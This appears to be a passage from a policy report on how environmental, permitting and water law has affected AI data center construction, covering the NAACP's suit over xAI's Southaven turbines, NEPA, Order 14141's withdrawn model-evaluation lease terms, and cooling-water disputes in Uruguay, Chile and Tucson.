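Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that CNBC reported 27 turbines in October 2026, while TechCrunch quoted the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying "at least 35." The second number probably refers to Memphis in March 2025. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, put the potential emissions at Southaven above 5,000 tons a year in its October 20, 2026 statement, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). That is double the figure from May, which suggests that xAI had added many more turbines, but the statement gives no count.

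In a January 2026 rule on emission standards for new turbines, the EPA wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. The rule's definition of a stationary turbine can also include one mounted on a vehicle. Nearly two weeks later, the news organization Floodlight filmed the Southaven turbines with a thermal camera and found some still running, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

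MZX Tech applied on August 22, 2025, for a permit to build a permanent plant on the same land, and Mississippi granted it on March 11, 2026. The permit allows 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1,200 megawatts and limits their nitrogen oxides to about 423 tons a year. Emails between EPA and state staff mention a "rush to get this permit finalized." The company's own modeling showed that even this cleaner plant would have effects above regulators' screening level as far as 20 kilometers away.

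The permit covers none of the 27 turbines in the complaint, which are different models. The unpermitted plant could emit 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt each year, nearly ten times the limit of about 0.35 tons that the permitted plant may emit.

### The arguments over the exemption

The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. It asked the court to shut down the turbines until xAI had permits, require the best available controls, and impose penalties. On May 6 it requested a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued.

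xAI's main defense is that the turbines are mobile and temporary, as Mississippi agreed before the first ones started running. The company has a fair point about reliance. It asked the responsible agency, received a written answer and applied for a permanent permit within a month. It also fitted catalytic controls to the smaller turbines and water injection, a weaker control, to the larger ones.

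The NAACP has the better argument on the wording of the rules. Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources without defining them, but EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines are not vehicles, because they don't propel themselves or carry anything. They are not nonroad engines either, because that category excludes any engine subject to the EPA's standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines above a certain size, and every turbine at Southaven is larger. The smallest model is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds.

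The NAACP argues that the exemption for temporary plants does not exist. Mississippi's rules mention facilities that stay at a site only temporarily, but provide for a permit that covers them wherever they go. xAI also put the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines, which makes it harder to call them temporary.

Even on the state's reading, the 12-month exemption was due to end on August 1, 2026, for the first three turbines and by mid-December for the other 24 in the complaint. xAI would have to remove each turbine by its date or find another reason why it needed no permit.

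Mississippi argues more broadly that the state and the EPA run the permit program together, and that a private group should not be able to overrule both. *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement* (Miller, 2026) describes how the state and the Justice Department tried to move the case away from whether xAI had violated the Act. Governor Tate Reeves also warned that shutting down the turbines would immediately harm the state's economy. Leaving such decisions to the state is a problem because Southaven's pollution also reaches Tennessee residents, and a state that gains the investment has less reason to consider the harm to its neighbors.

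### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15, 2026, the federal government asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) depends on who may enforce the Clean Air Act, not on whether the turbines are mobile. The Act lets the government intervene in any citizen suit. The department argued that this includes a right to end the suit, because citizens only supplement government enforcement. It also argued that the Constitution gives the president the power to execute federal law, so a private group could not seek fines payable to the Treasury over the government's objection.

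The department also made a national security argument, although it said the court had no power to review its reasons. Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer, said in a declaration that only three advanced models were suitable for critical work on classified networks, and that xAI's Grok was one of them. He said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a recent operation. Limits on xAI's energy or computing capacity could prevent the military from using and upgrading Grok.

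The declaration explains why the military values Grok but is less convincing as a reason to run these particular turbines. A finished model is easy to serve from other data centers. By late 2026 xAI was also sharing Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, so it could presumably have kept enough capacity for the military after losing some power.

In July the department told the court that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes this as correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing. The EPA was supporting an end to the case six months after publishing the text that undercut xAI's main defense. These positions are compatible because an agency can believe a company needs a permit and still choose not to enforce the rule.

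### The rulings of October 2026

Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion on October 19. She allowed the EPA administrator to join the case but found nothing in the Act that let the government end it alone. She wrote that the court "does not share the 'serious constitutional doubts'" the government raised.

The government had already appealed on September 18, arguing that Judge Brown's delay amounted to a refusal. Brown called the appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, declined to pause the case. Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it still wanted to take part, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department responded with a claim against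 the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit. Since Brown had just rejected that argument, the claim may be more useful for a later appeal than for changing her mind.

On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits did not take over the president's power. In her view, citizens who sue under the Act seek penalties to redress harm to themselves, because the threat of a fine discourages further pollution. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but did not consider the court bound by that view.

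The ruling removed xAI's main legal defense but did not establish that the company had broken the law. The NAACP must still prove its factual claims, including how much the turbines can emit and whether each company owned or operated them. If it does, the judge would then have to choose a remedy.

The court had scheduled a hearing on the preliminary injunction for August 24, but on October 20 the plaintiffs' lawyers still described the plant as operating. As of November 22, Earthjustice's page about the case listed no injunction, and its newest item was the October 30 ruling.

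An appeal could change the outcome. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges warned that citizen suits might usurp the president's power to enforce the law. Seven others disagreed, partly because the federal government had supported that suit. The government opposes the suit against xAI, so some of those seven could side with the company.

### The largest penalty and the cost of idle chips

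The maximum penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint makes three claims: building and running the plant without a state permit, doing so without a major-source permit, and breaking the rules on hazardous pollutants. If each claim counts as one violation a day, the maximum is $373,278 a day. The total from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines were on site, to December 5, 2026, would be about $184 million.

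The same 495 megawatts can run about $9.9 billion worth of servers and networking, at the costs given earlier and after allowing for cooling. If that equipment lasts five years, it loses about $5.4 million in value every day whether or not it has power:

$9.9 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $5.4 million a day

Leaving the chips idle would therefore cost more than 14 times the maximum penalty for three violations a day, before counting lost revenue or the advantage to competitors. The gap would nearly close if a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum for a single claim to about $3.4 million a day. But a court would probably not do so, because the complaint treats the plant as one source.

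The actual penalty would probably be lower than the maximum. Judges consider whether a company acted in good faith, and the state's letter would help xAI show that it did. They also consider how much the company gained by not complying, but the penalty cannot exceed the daily cap, even if the gain was larger.

An injunction would cost xAI far more than penalties because it could leave the chips without power. That cost would shrink as xAI replaced the old turbines with permitted ones. If xAI finishes the permitted plant before the case ends, an order against the old turbines might barely affect the data center, and the NAACP would be left mainly with its claim for penalties. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit does not excuse a company for having built without one.

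### Whether the law delayed any training

The turbines at both sites kept running through the complaints, the lawsuit and the rulings. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest data center in Epoch AI's inventory. No court or agency had stopped a training run there, and the filings show no long delay.

They do show one short delay. In December 2025 xAI's consultants told the state that nine newly delivered turbines would not run until workers had fitted pollution controls. Satellite images and other records the NAACP cites indicate that the catalytic systems were still unfinished on January 8, 2026, three weeks after the turbines were due on site. The first 18 turbines were already running, so the delay probably slowed the expansion of Colossus 2 without interrupting the chips already there.

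Obeying the ban on building before getting a permit would have delayed xAI much longer. Mississippi took about six and a half months to approve the permanent plant. If xAI had waited until it got a permit on March 11, 2026, and then installed its first 18 turbines as fast as it actually did, they would all have been running in mid-June 2026 instead of early November 2025. If chips for all 400 megawatts had been ready and had no other source of power, that seven-month delay would have cost nearly $1 billion in depreciation. The maximum penalty for three violations a day, from the first turbines to December 2026, is less than a fifth of that.

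A company in xAI's position therefore had a strong financial reason to build first. xAI may not have acted for that reason, however, because Mississippi had told it that it didn't need a permit.

xAI got a more accommodating regulator by moving the plant across the state line, but it was still subject to the federal Clean Air Act, which is harder to escape by relocating than a county's zoning rules.

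### Other developers

Building before getting a permit saves time only if the equipment arrives before the permit would. xAI could get trailer-mounted turbines within weeks, so waiting for the permit would have delayed the whole project. A developer that orders large turbines years in advance can get its permit while it waits for delivery. In Abilene, Texas approved a gas plant for OpenAI's data center in six days, so building first would have saved almost no time.

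The October 30 ruling should worry developers who rely on informal approval from a state. Before the ruling, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that citizens can sometimes sue even where a state agency has signed off. But a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one interprets Mississippi's plan. A developer in a state whose plan is worded differently could still argue for an exemption, although the federal definitions would weigh against that argument.

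Enforcement also depends on having a plaintiff who can show harm. The NAACP has more than 140 members in DeSoto County, including a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. It also had two experienced legal groups working for it. A company that builds in a remote desert may have no neighbors close enough to show harm, and if the state and the EPA both decline to act, there may be nobody able to enforce the permit rules.

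Developers can also build a lot of gas power without becoming a major source of nitrogen oxides. At the emission rate Mississippi allowed for the permanent plant, a site would need about 710 megawatts of turbines to reach the 250-ton threshold, though another pollutant might cross its own threshold sooner. At the rate of xAI's unpermitted fleet, a site would reach 250 tons with 73 megawatts.

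## 2025: federal land, environmental review and the withdrawn safety terms

A data center on private land, like SpaceXAI's, seldom needs a federal environmental review. One on federal land usually does, and the government, as landlord, can also attach terms to the lease. In a January 2025 order, President Joe Biden used such terms to ask AI companies for security measures and model evaluations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in July, before any company had signed a lease with those terms.

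### When a data center needs a federal review

NEPA covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves, according to the Supreme Court opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *ADMINISTRATIVE LAW-NEPA-DEFERENCE TO ADMINISTRATION*. A data center can fall under NEPA if it uses federal land, takes federal money or needs a federal permit, but most do none of these. A company typically buys farmland, raises private capital, gets its air permit from a state agency and signs a contract with a state-regulated utility. Congress also exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA, so even an air permit from the EPA does not trigger a review.

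A project on private land is most likely to trigger federal environmental review by filling a stream or wetland, which may require a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. General permits cover many commercial projects that fill up to half an acre, so a developer can often avoid an individual review by moving a building to stay within that limit.

When NEPA applies, the agency chooses among three levels of study. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have no significant effect, and takes little time. If no exclusion fits, the agency can write an environmental assessment, a shorter study to determine whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. To do so, it announces the study, decides which effects and alternatives to examine, usually publishes a draft for comment, and then issues a final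 statement and a decision.

Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took about four and a half years on average, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, though agencies can extend them. Many developers build a data center in less than two years.

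### What Seven County changed

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court made these reviews harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railroad after a review of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). An appeals court found the review inadequate, partly because the Board had not fully studied the extra oil drilling and refining that the railroad would make possible.

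The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Reason, 2025).

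The Court also said that a judge does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed review, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. This may be the ruling's most important point for developers, because construction of a data center on federal land could continue even if opponents win their case.

Lawyers disagree about whether the decision restored NEPA or weakened it. Schiff and Yates, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that some lower courts had turned a duty to study environmental effects into a way to block infrastructure. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the Texas Law Review, treats the decision as possibly part of a wider unraveling of environmental protection. Both readings imply that a NEPA lawsuit is now a less effective way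 to delay a data center. Whether a review must consider the risks of the AI itself is a separate question.

### A missed notice in Virginia

State procedural requirements can be stricter. In December 2023, Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park for the Digital Gateway, a complex of up to 37 data centers planned by the companies QTS and Compass. Residents sued, and on August 7, 2025, a county judge declared the rezoning void because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing.

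The developers appealed. The ruling did not prohibit data centers on the land, since a county can correct such a mistake by advertising another hearing and voting again. But the board's chair, who had voted for the project, left office within weeks, and the next chair had campaigned against data center expansion. A second vote was therefore risky for the developers.

The residents won on a rule about newspaper notices because breaking it invalidated the developers' zoning. The judge did not rule on noise, power or harm to the battlefield, and Virginia has no equivalent of NEPA for private projects. After *Seven County*, a much larger error in a federal review might have no consequence for a developer beyond a revised report.

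### The January order, clause by clause

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center." The order defined such a center as one capable of developing a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

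Applicants had to submit a security plan and describe the "proposed frontier AI training work" at the site. Air agencies and utilities do not normally ask about training.

Section 4(h) listed the terms that the two departments were to put in the leases:

| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| (i) | Aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 |
| (ii) | Obtain enough new clean power for the data center, matched hour by hour |
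| (iii) | Pay all costs, including environmental reviews, power lines, decommissioning and market rent |
| (iv) | Follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security |
| (v) | Sign an agreement on model research and evaluation with the AI Safety Institute |
| (vi) | Report investors, and limit the role of any the government considers a security risk |
| (vii) | Join recurring national security assessments and offer the government access to models |
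| (viii) | Plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms |
| (ix) | Explore sources such as geothermal power and long-duration storage |
| (x) | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or help to qualify such chips |

The security clause expressly covered "AI model weights," the parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models, was to help identify the standards. The Defense Department was to write regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations.

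The evaluation clause was weaker. It called for a memorandum of understanding, which often creates no enforceable duties, to support "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" aimed at assessing national security and other significant risks. It did not require a model to pass any test, and it gave the institute no power to delay a training run or prevent a release.

The institute would also have made its agreement with the data center's owner or operator, which might not be the AI developer. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The clause covered models that anyone developed at the site, but an owner could provide access to a tenant's model only if its contract with the tenant allowed it.

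OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024 without getting any land in return. The clause would have added little for them, but more for Meta and xAI, which had announced no such agreements.

The clean power requirement was probably the most expensive term. The order required clean supply to match use every hour, while many companies buy only enough renewable electricity to equal their total use over a year. A one-gigawatt site running on solar alone and drawing 70 percent of its capacity on average would need about 2.8 gigawatts of panels, assuming they average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, plus enough batteries to get through the night. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

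In return, the order offered companies land and faster permits. Agencies were to assign staff to the environmental reviews, prepare one general study that later reviews could build on, and try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. That target left less than a year for reviews that had often taken several years.

### The July order

Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Order 14141 remained in effect until July 23. Before then, the Energy Department continued to carry out part of it and published a list of 16 possible sites in April. The administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

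Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked the earlier order in a single sentence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified this by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms, and the new order does not replace either.

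The new order applies to any data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI, whether for training or inference. It also covers power lines, chip factories, and gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment. Projects that qualify may receive several kinds of help:

- loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements from the federal government;
- new categorical exclusions from NEPA, and a place in a federal program that coordinates permits and publishes their schedules;
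- changes to EPA rules under the air, water and toxic-waste laws;
- a possible new general permit for work in streams and wetlands;
- leases on federal land, including military bases and former industrial sites.

The order also limits NEPA reviews by presuming that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require one. At the construction costs given earlier, a site with one gigawatt of IT power could receive almost $19 billion in federal aid and still benefit from the presumption. A court might not accept the presumption, because an executive order cannot amend a statute such as NEPA.

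Much of this help is also available on private land. The January order had reserved its main benefits for companies willing to accept the lease terms, but after July a company could get faster permits without leasing federal land.

### Federal sites in late 2026

The government still sets conditions for the use of its land, but they concern power, money and military needs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes plans for a former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The investment firm Brookfield would build a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and NextEra Energy would add 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The project is supposed to produce more electricity than it uses, in line with a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher bills. The announcement includes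 no commitment to test models or protect their weights.

In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases on 25-year leases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone. Companies must also be able to keep the base supplied for 14 days if the grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

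At two other bases, the Army would receive computing capacity in exchange for land, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"). The Army also wants the developers at those bases to supply their own power and achieve net-zero water use.

| Site | Developer | Plan | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy Department) | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 GW on federal and private land | Limited grading starting in November 2026; first 800 MW due from 2028 |
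| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy Department) | Brookfield and NextEra | 1.8 GW | Developers selected by July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy Department) | Amentum | Data center with 2 GW of on-site generation | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy Department) | None | Two proposed sites | Department not accepting the proposals it had requested, August 2026 |
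| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres, about $2 billion | Exclusive talks from March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres, about $2 billion | Exclusive talks from March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Nine further Army bases | None | Power plants, preferably with data centers | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

The Savannah River entry comes from World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), and the Oak Ridge entry comes from Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The January 2025 order had set a target of full operation by the end of 2027, but in late 2026 none of these projects was close to running a frontier model.

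Old nuclear sites have high-capacity power lines and plenty of land, but some of the land is contaminated. The cleanup at Paducah may last until 2065, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials also see federal land as a way around local opposition. County zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, but whether it binds a private tenant there is less certain. A company that moves from private to federal land may therefore avoid a county vote but face review under NEPA.

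Portsmouth, the largest project, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a data center is on federal land. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, held a groundbreaking at the former uranium plant in March 2026. Two months later it applied to Ohio's environmental agency to build on about 1,016 acres of private land nearby. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company would use both areas for a combined 10 gigawatts but had not decided how to divide that capacity between them.

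Federal permitting has already changed the layout of the private part of the plan and delayed some of the work. SB Energy needed permission from the Army Corps to disturb streams and wetlands. In September, a federal notice reported that the permit would be late because the company had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site. The area in its application fell to less than 500 acres, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy said it also had other reasons for the change, and still planned 10 gigawatts.

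OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the complex for 20 years. Its promises include closed-loop cooling, a $40 million community fund and annual progress reports, with SB Energy paying for grid upgrades (Forster, 2026). Pike County is negotiating separately, and its draft terms would give local governments and schools $1.5 billion if SB Energy completes 17 buildings, in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption on each (Pike County, 2026). Of the $1.5 billion, $120 million would be due even if no building operated. County commissioners approved the nonbinding draft on November 18, hours after negotiators finished it (Salley, 2026).

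### What the withdrawn terms could have reached

Order 14141 was the main US attempt to make AI safety terms part of decisions about where to build data centers, but those terms never bound anyone. Even if the order had stayed in force, it would not have applied to any of the five leading sites of late 2026, which are all on private land. A developer that disliked the terms could have trained its models on private land and either used a federal site for other work or not used one at all.

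At Portsmouth, the developer might have been able to avoid the lease terms without leaving the county. The terms would have covered a data center on the government's land but probably not one on the farmland next door, even if both used the same power plants.

The exchange was also a poor deal for many companies. They would have had to pay market rent and all the costs of review, buy clean power matched to their use hour by hour, and plan to buy American chips, while competitors on private land could burn gas. Evaluation would have cost little by comparison. But the order put all these terms in one package, so a company that objected only to the power rules had a reason to avoid the safety terms as well. SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts of gas generation for Portsmouth, which would not have qualified under the order without carbon capture.

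Requiring safety commitments in exchange for federal land was arguably a good idea that came too early. In January 2025 a developer could still find private sites fairly easily. Since then local opposition has grown and large grid connections have become harder to get, which makes federal land more valuable. OpenAI's share of Portsmouth would exceed the combined IT power of today's five leading sites, even after subtracting the power used for cooling. A government offering land for a project of that size could probably get a binding agreement to evaluate models and secure their weights, if it asked for little else.

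Such terms would last longer in a signed lease than in an executive order. A new president can revoke an order in a day without consulting Congress, and Order 14141 lasted 190 days before Trump revoked it. A lease would bind the company until it expired, unless the government agreed to release it, but normally only the government could enforce it. The NAACP could keep suing xAI despite the Justice Department's objections because Congress had put the permit requirement in a statute and let citizens enforce it. Nobody outside the government had a comparable right to enforce the evaluations in Order 14141.

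## 2025 to 2026: water rights and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and evaporating water is often the most efficient way to remove it. A company that cools this way needs a right to the water or a supplier willing to sell it. Since 2020, agencies, courts and a city council have refused or questioned water supplies for several data centers, and the developers mostly responded by changing their cooling plans.

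### How cooling uses water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides cooling into two stages. First, air or liquid carries heat away from the servers. AI chips often need liquid cooling, which runs in a closed loop and consumes almost no water. Second, the building releases the heat outdoors, and this stage largely determines how much water the site uses.

An evaporative system removes heat by evaporating some of its water in cooling towers. A dry system blows outside air across coils, like a car radiator. Many newer sites use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water only on hot days.

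The term "closed loop" can be misleading because it usually describes only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues describe a data center under construction in Indiana whose closed-loop system recirculates the same water. The site has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day because it will evaporate water to cool the building in extreme heat.

Dry cooling uses about 10 percent more energy than evaporative cooling on average and roughly 20 percent more on a hot day, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). Other companies' disclosures, collected by Han and colleagues, show a larger difference, with evaporative cooling saving 25 to 35 percent of a site's electricity, especially in summer. If the grid connection is fixed, the extra power for dry cooling leaves less for the chips. On these figures, a dry-cooled site could run between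 a sixth and a third fewer chips on the hottest days than an evaporative one.

### A one-gigawatt site under two designs

The usual measure of a data center's water use is liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computing hardware uses. Han and colleagues give 1.13 liters for one large cloud company and 0.14 for another. Both are averages across many sites and climates, but they can stand in for a site that evaporates a lot of water and one that is mostly dry. A site with one gigawatt of IT power, running at 70 percent of capacity on average, uses:

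1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 6.1 billion kWh a year

The table gives the water in liters and in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1.23 million liters. The last row is based on the City of Tucson (2025), which equated 440 acre-feet a year with the water use of one golf course or 1,760 houses.

| | Evaporative | Mostly dry |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed per kWh | 1.13 liters | 0.14 liters |
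| Consumed per year | 6.9 billion liters (5,600 acre-feet) | 0.86 billion liters (700 acre-feet) |
| Withdrawn per year | 8.9 billion liters (7,200 acre-feet) | 1.2 billion liters (990 acre-feet) |
| Tucson houses supplied by the amount withdrawn | About 29,000 | About 4,000 |

Alfalfa in the Arizona desert needs roughly 6 acre-feet of water per acre each year, so the evaporative site would consume about as much water as 900 acres of alfalfa.

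Avoiding most of this water adds little to the cost of an AI site. Electricity for such a site costs about $480 million a year at the price used earlier, so using 10 percent more would add $48 million, less than 1 percent of the owner's annual cost for the site. A developer that loses its water supply therefore has little reason to abandon the project if it can get the extra power.

### What the utility has to build

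Water utilities, like grid operators, must be able to meet demand on the day of the year when it is highest. Planners use the peaking factor, which is the ratio of that day's use to an average day's. Han and colleagues estimate a peaking factor of 2.2 or more for sites with cooling towers. They estimate at least 6.45 for a data center in Iowa that evaporates water only in hot weather and so uses nearly all its water in a few weeks.

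Applied to the two designs, these ratios give:

Evaporative: 6.4 million gallons on an average day × 2.2 ≈ 14 million gallons on the peak day

Mostly dry: 0.89 million gallons on an average day × 6.45 ≈ 5.7 million gallons on the peak day

The second site withdraws about a seventh as much water over the year as the first but needs two-fifths as much capacity. A developer can truthfully advertise low annual use while asking a town for more capacity than the town has. In the latest national survey, from 2006, water systems serving more than 500,000 people had an average of 9.4 million gallons a day of spare capacity, while those serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had less than 1 million.

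Expanding a water system can take as long as expanding the grid. The Indiana data center may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when a project costing more than $1 billion is due to deliver the data center's full water allocation. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a water authority representative said "we just don't have the water."

### Who may take the water

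In most western states, whoever first put a river's water to use holds the oldest right to it, and in a drought takes the full amount before holders of newer rights get any. A data center that applied for a right today would be last in line. A company that wants a dependable supply may instead buy an older right, often from a farm, and ask the state to approve the new use. The state mainly checks whether the change would harm other users.

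Eastern states generally started from riparian law, under which anyone who owns land along a river may make reasonable use of the water. Nobody has seniority, so users share the shortage in a drought. Many of these states now also require permits for large withdrawals.

Rules for groundwater vary even more. Texas landowners can generally pump what lies under their land unless a local conservation district limits them. Arizona has restricted new pumping in its most depleted areas since 1980, but it let existing users keep their rights. Owners can sell some of those rights separately from the land, and the buyer may pump from a new well in the same area if the state approves. Arizona's requirement to prove a 100-year water supply applies to housing subdivisions, so a data center with its own groundwater right does not have to meet it.

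Few data centers hold water rights themselves. Han and colleagues give figures for six companies, which take 93 to 100 percent of their water from municipal systems, so the service agreement with the local utility matters most. The utility can refuse a customer it lacks the capacity to serve, cap the volume, or make the customer pay for new pipes. West Des Moines, Iowa, announced in 2022 that it would consider further data centers only if they significantly reduced their peak water use.

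A site that cools by evaporation must also dispose of wastewater. Evaporation concentrates salts and treatment chemicals in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it. Releasing it into a river requires a permit under the federal Clean Water Act. Most sites send it to the city sewer instead, which needs enough treatment capacity. The Indiana site reserved capacity for 4 million gallons of wastewater a day.

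### Google in Uruguay and Chile

In 2020, Google announced a data center in Uruguay that could have used up to 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day, according to Data Center Dynamics. The environment ministry refused a license because of the cooling water, according to BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter*. In 2023, a year of severe drought, Google submitted a new design with air-cooled chillers, one building instead of two, and a third of the original capacity. The ministry approved this version, and Google began construction.

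In Santiago, Chile, Google received a permit in 2020 for a $200 million data center that would have drawn on the aquifer beneath the city. Residents and the municipality of Cerrillos sued, although the municipality later withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google replied that it had applied in 2022 to switch to air cooling, Rappler reports, so the lawsuit may have changed the design well before the court ruled. In September 2024 Google said it would restart the project from scratch, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one on environmental* (2024).

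### Tucson and Project Blue

In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, agreed to rezone 290 acres outside Tucson and sell them to Beale Infrastructure for a data center called Project Blue. The campus would need 400 to 600 megawatts when complete, according to New Project Media's *ZONING*. Planning documents named Amazon Web Services as the user. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the city could supply the campus with cooling water.

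The city's draft agreement shows how much a utility can ask for. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, Beale would have used drinking water for less than two years and then switched to treated wastewater, delivered through a pipeline it would have paid for. The city would have capped the volume, charged a premium and damages for exceeding it, and cut off the supply if Beale did not pay. Beale would also have paid about $750 per acre-foot to replace the water. The project and a second site would eventually have used 1,910 acre-feet a year, bringing that charge to about $1.4 million a year, which is small compared with the $3.6 billion cost of the project's first phase alone.

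On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations after weeks of public anger over water, electricity and secrecy (AZ Luminaria, 2025). The city manager said the project was dead.

But Beale already had the county's approval, and it waived a term in the sale contract that called for annexation. It also switched to air cooling without asking the utility for more power, telling the county that "less energy is made available for computing," according to the Arizona Daily Star. In December the state's utility regulators approved its electricity agreement 4 to 1.

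The change in cooling may have led Amazon, Beale's main customer, to leave the project. Amazon withdrew after the switch, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). But Amazon had said in August that it had no commitment to the project, so it may have had other reasons.

The site still needed some water. A company tied to the project obtained old groundwater rights and a state permit to pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year from two wells. The state checked that the rights were valid and that the wells would not harm others nearby, but it did not consider whether a data center was a good use of the water.

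The Arizona Daily Star reports that Beale expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, mostly for kitchens, bathrooms and fire safety, plus 1 to 3 million gallons to fill the cooling loop. The original plan for the first phase alone was 440 acre-feet. The council's refusal therefore saved a lot of water, but the data center will now use groundwater instead of the treated wastewater the city had offered for the long term.

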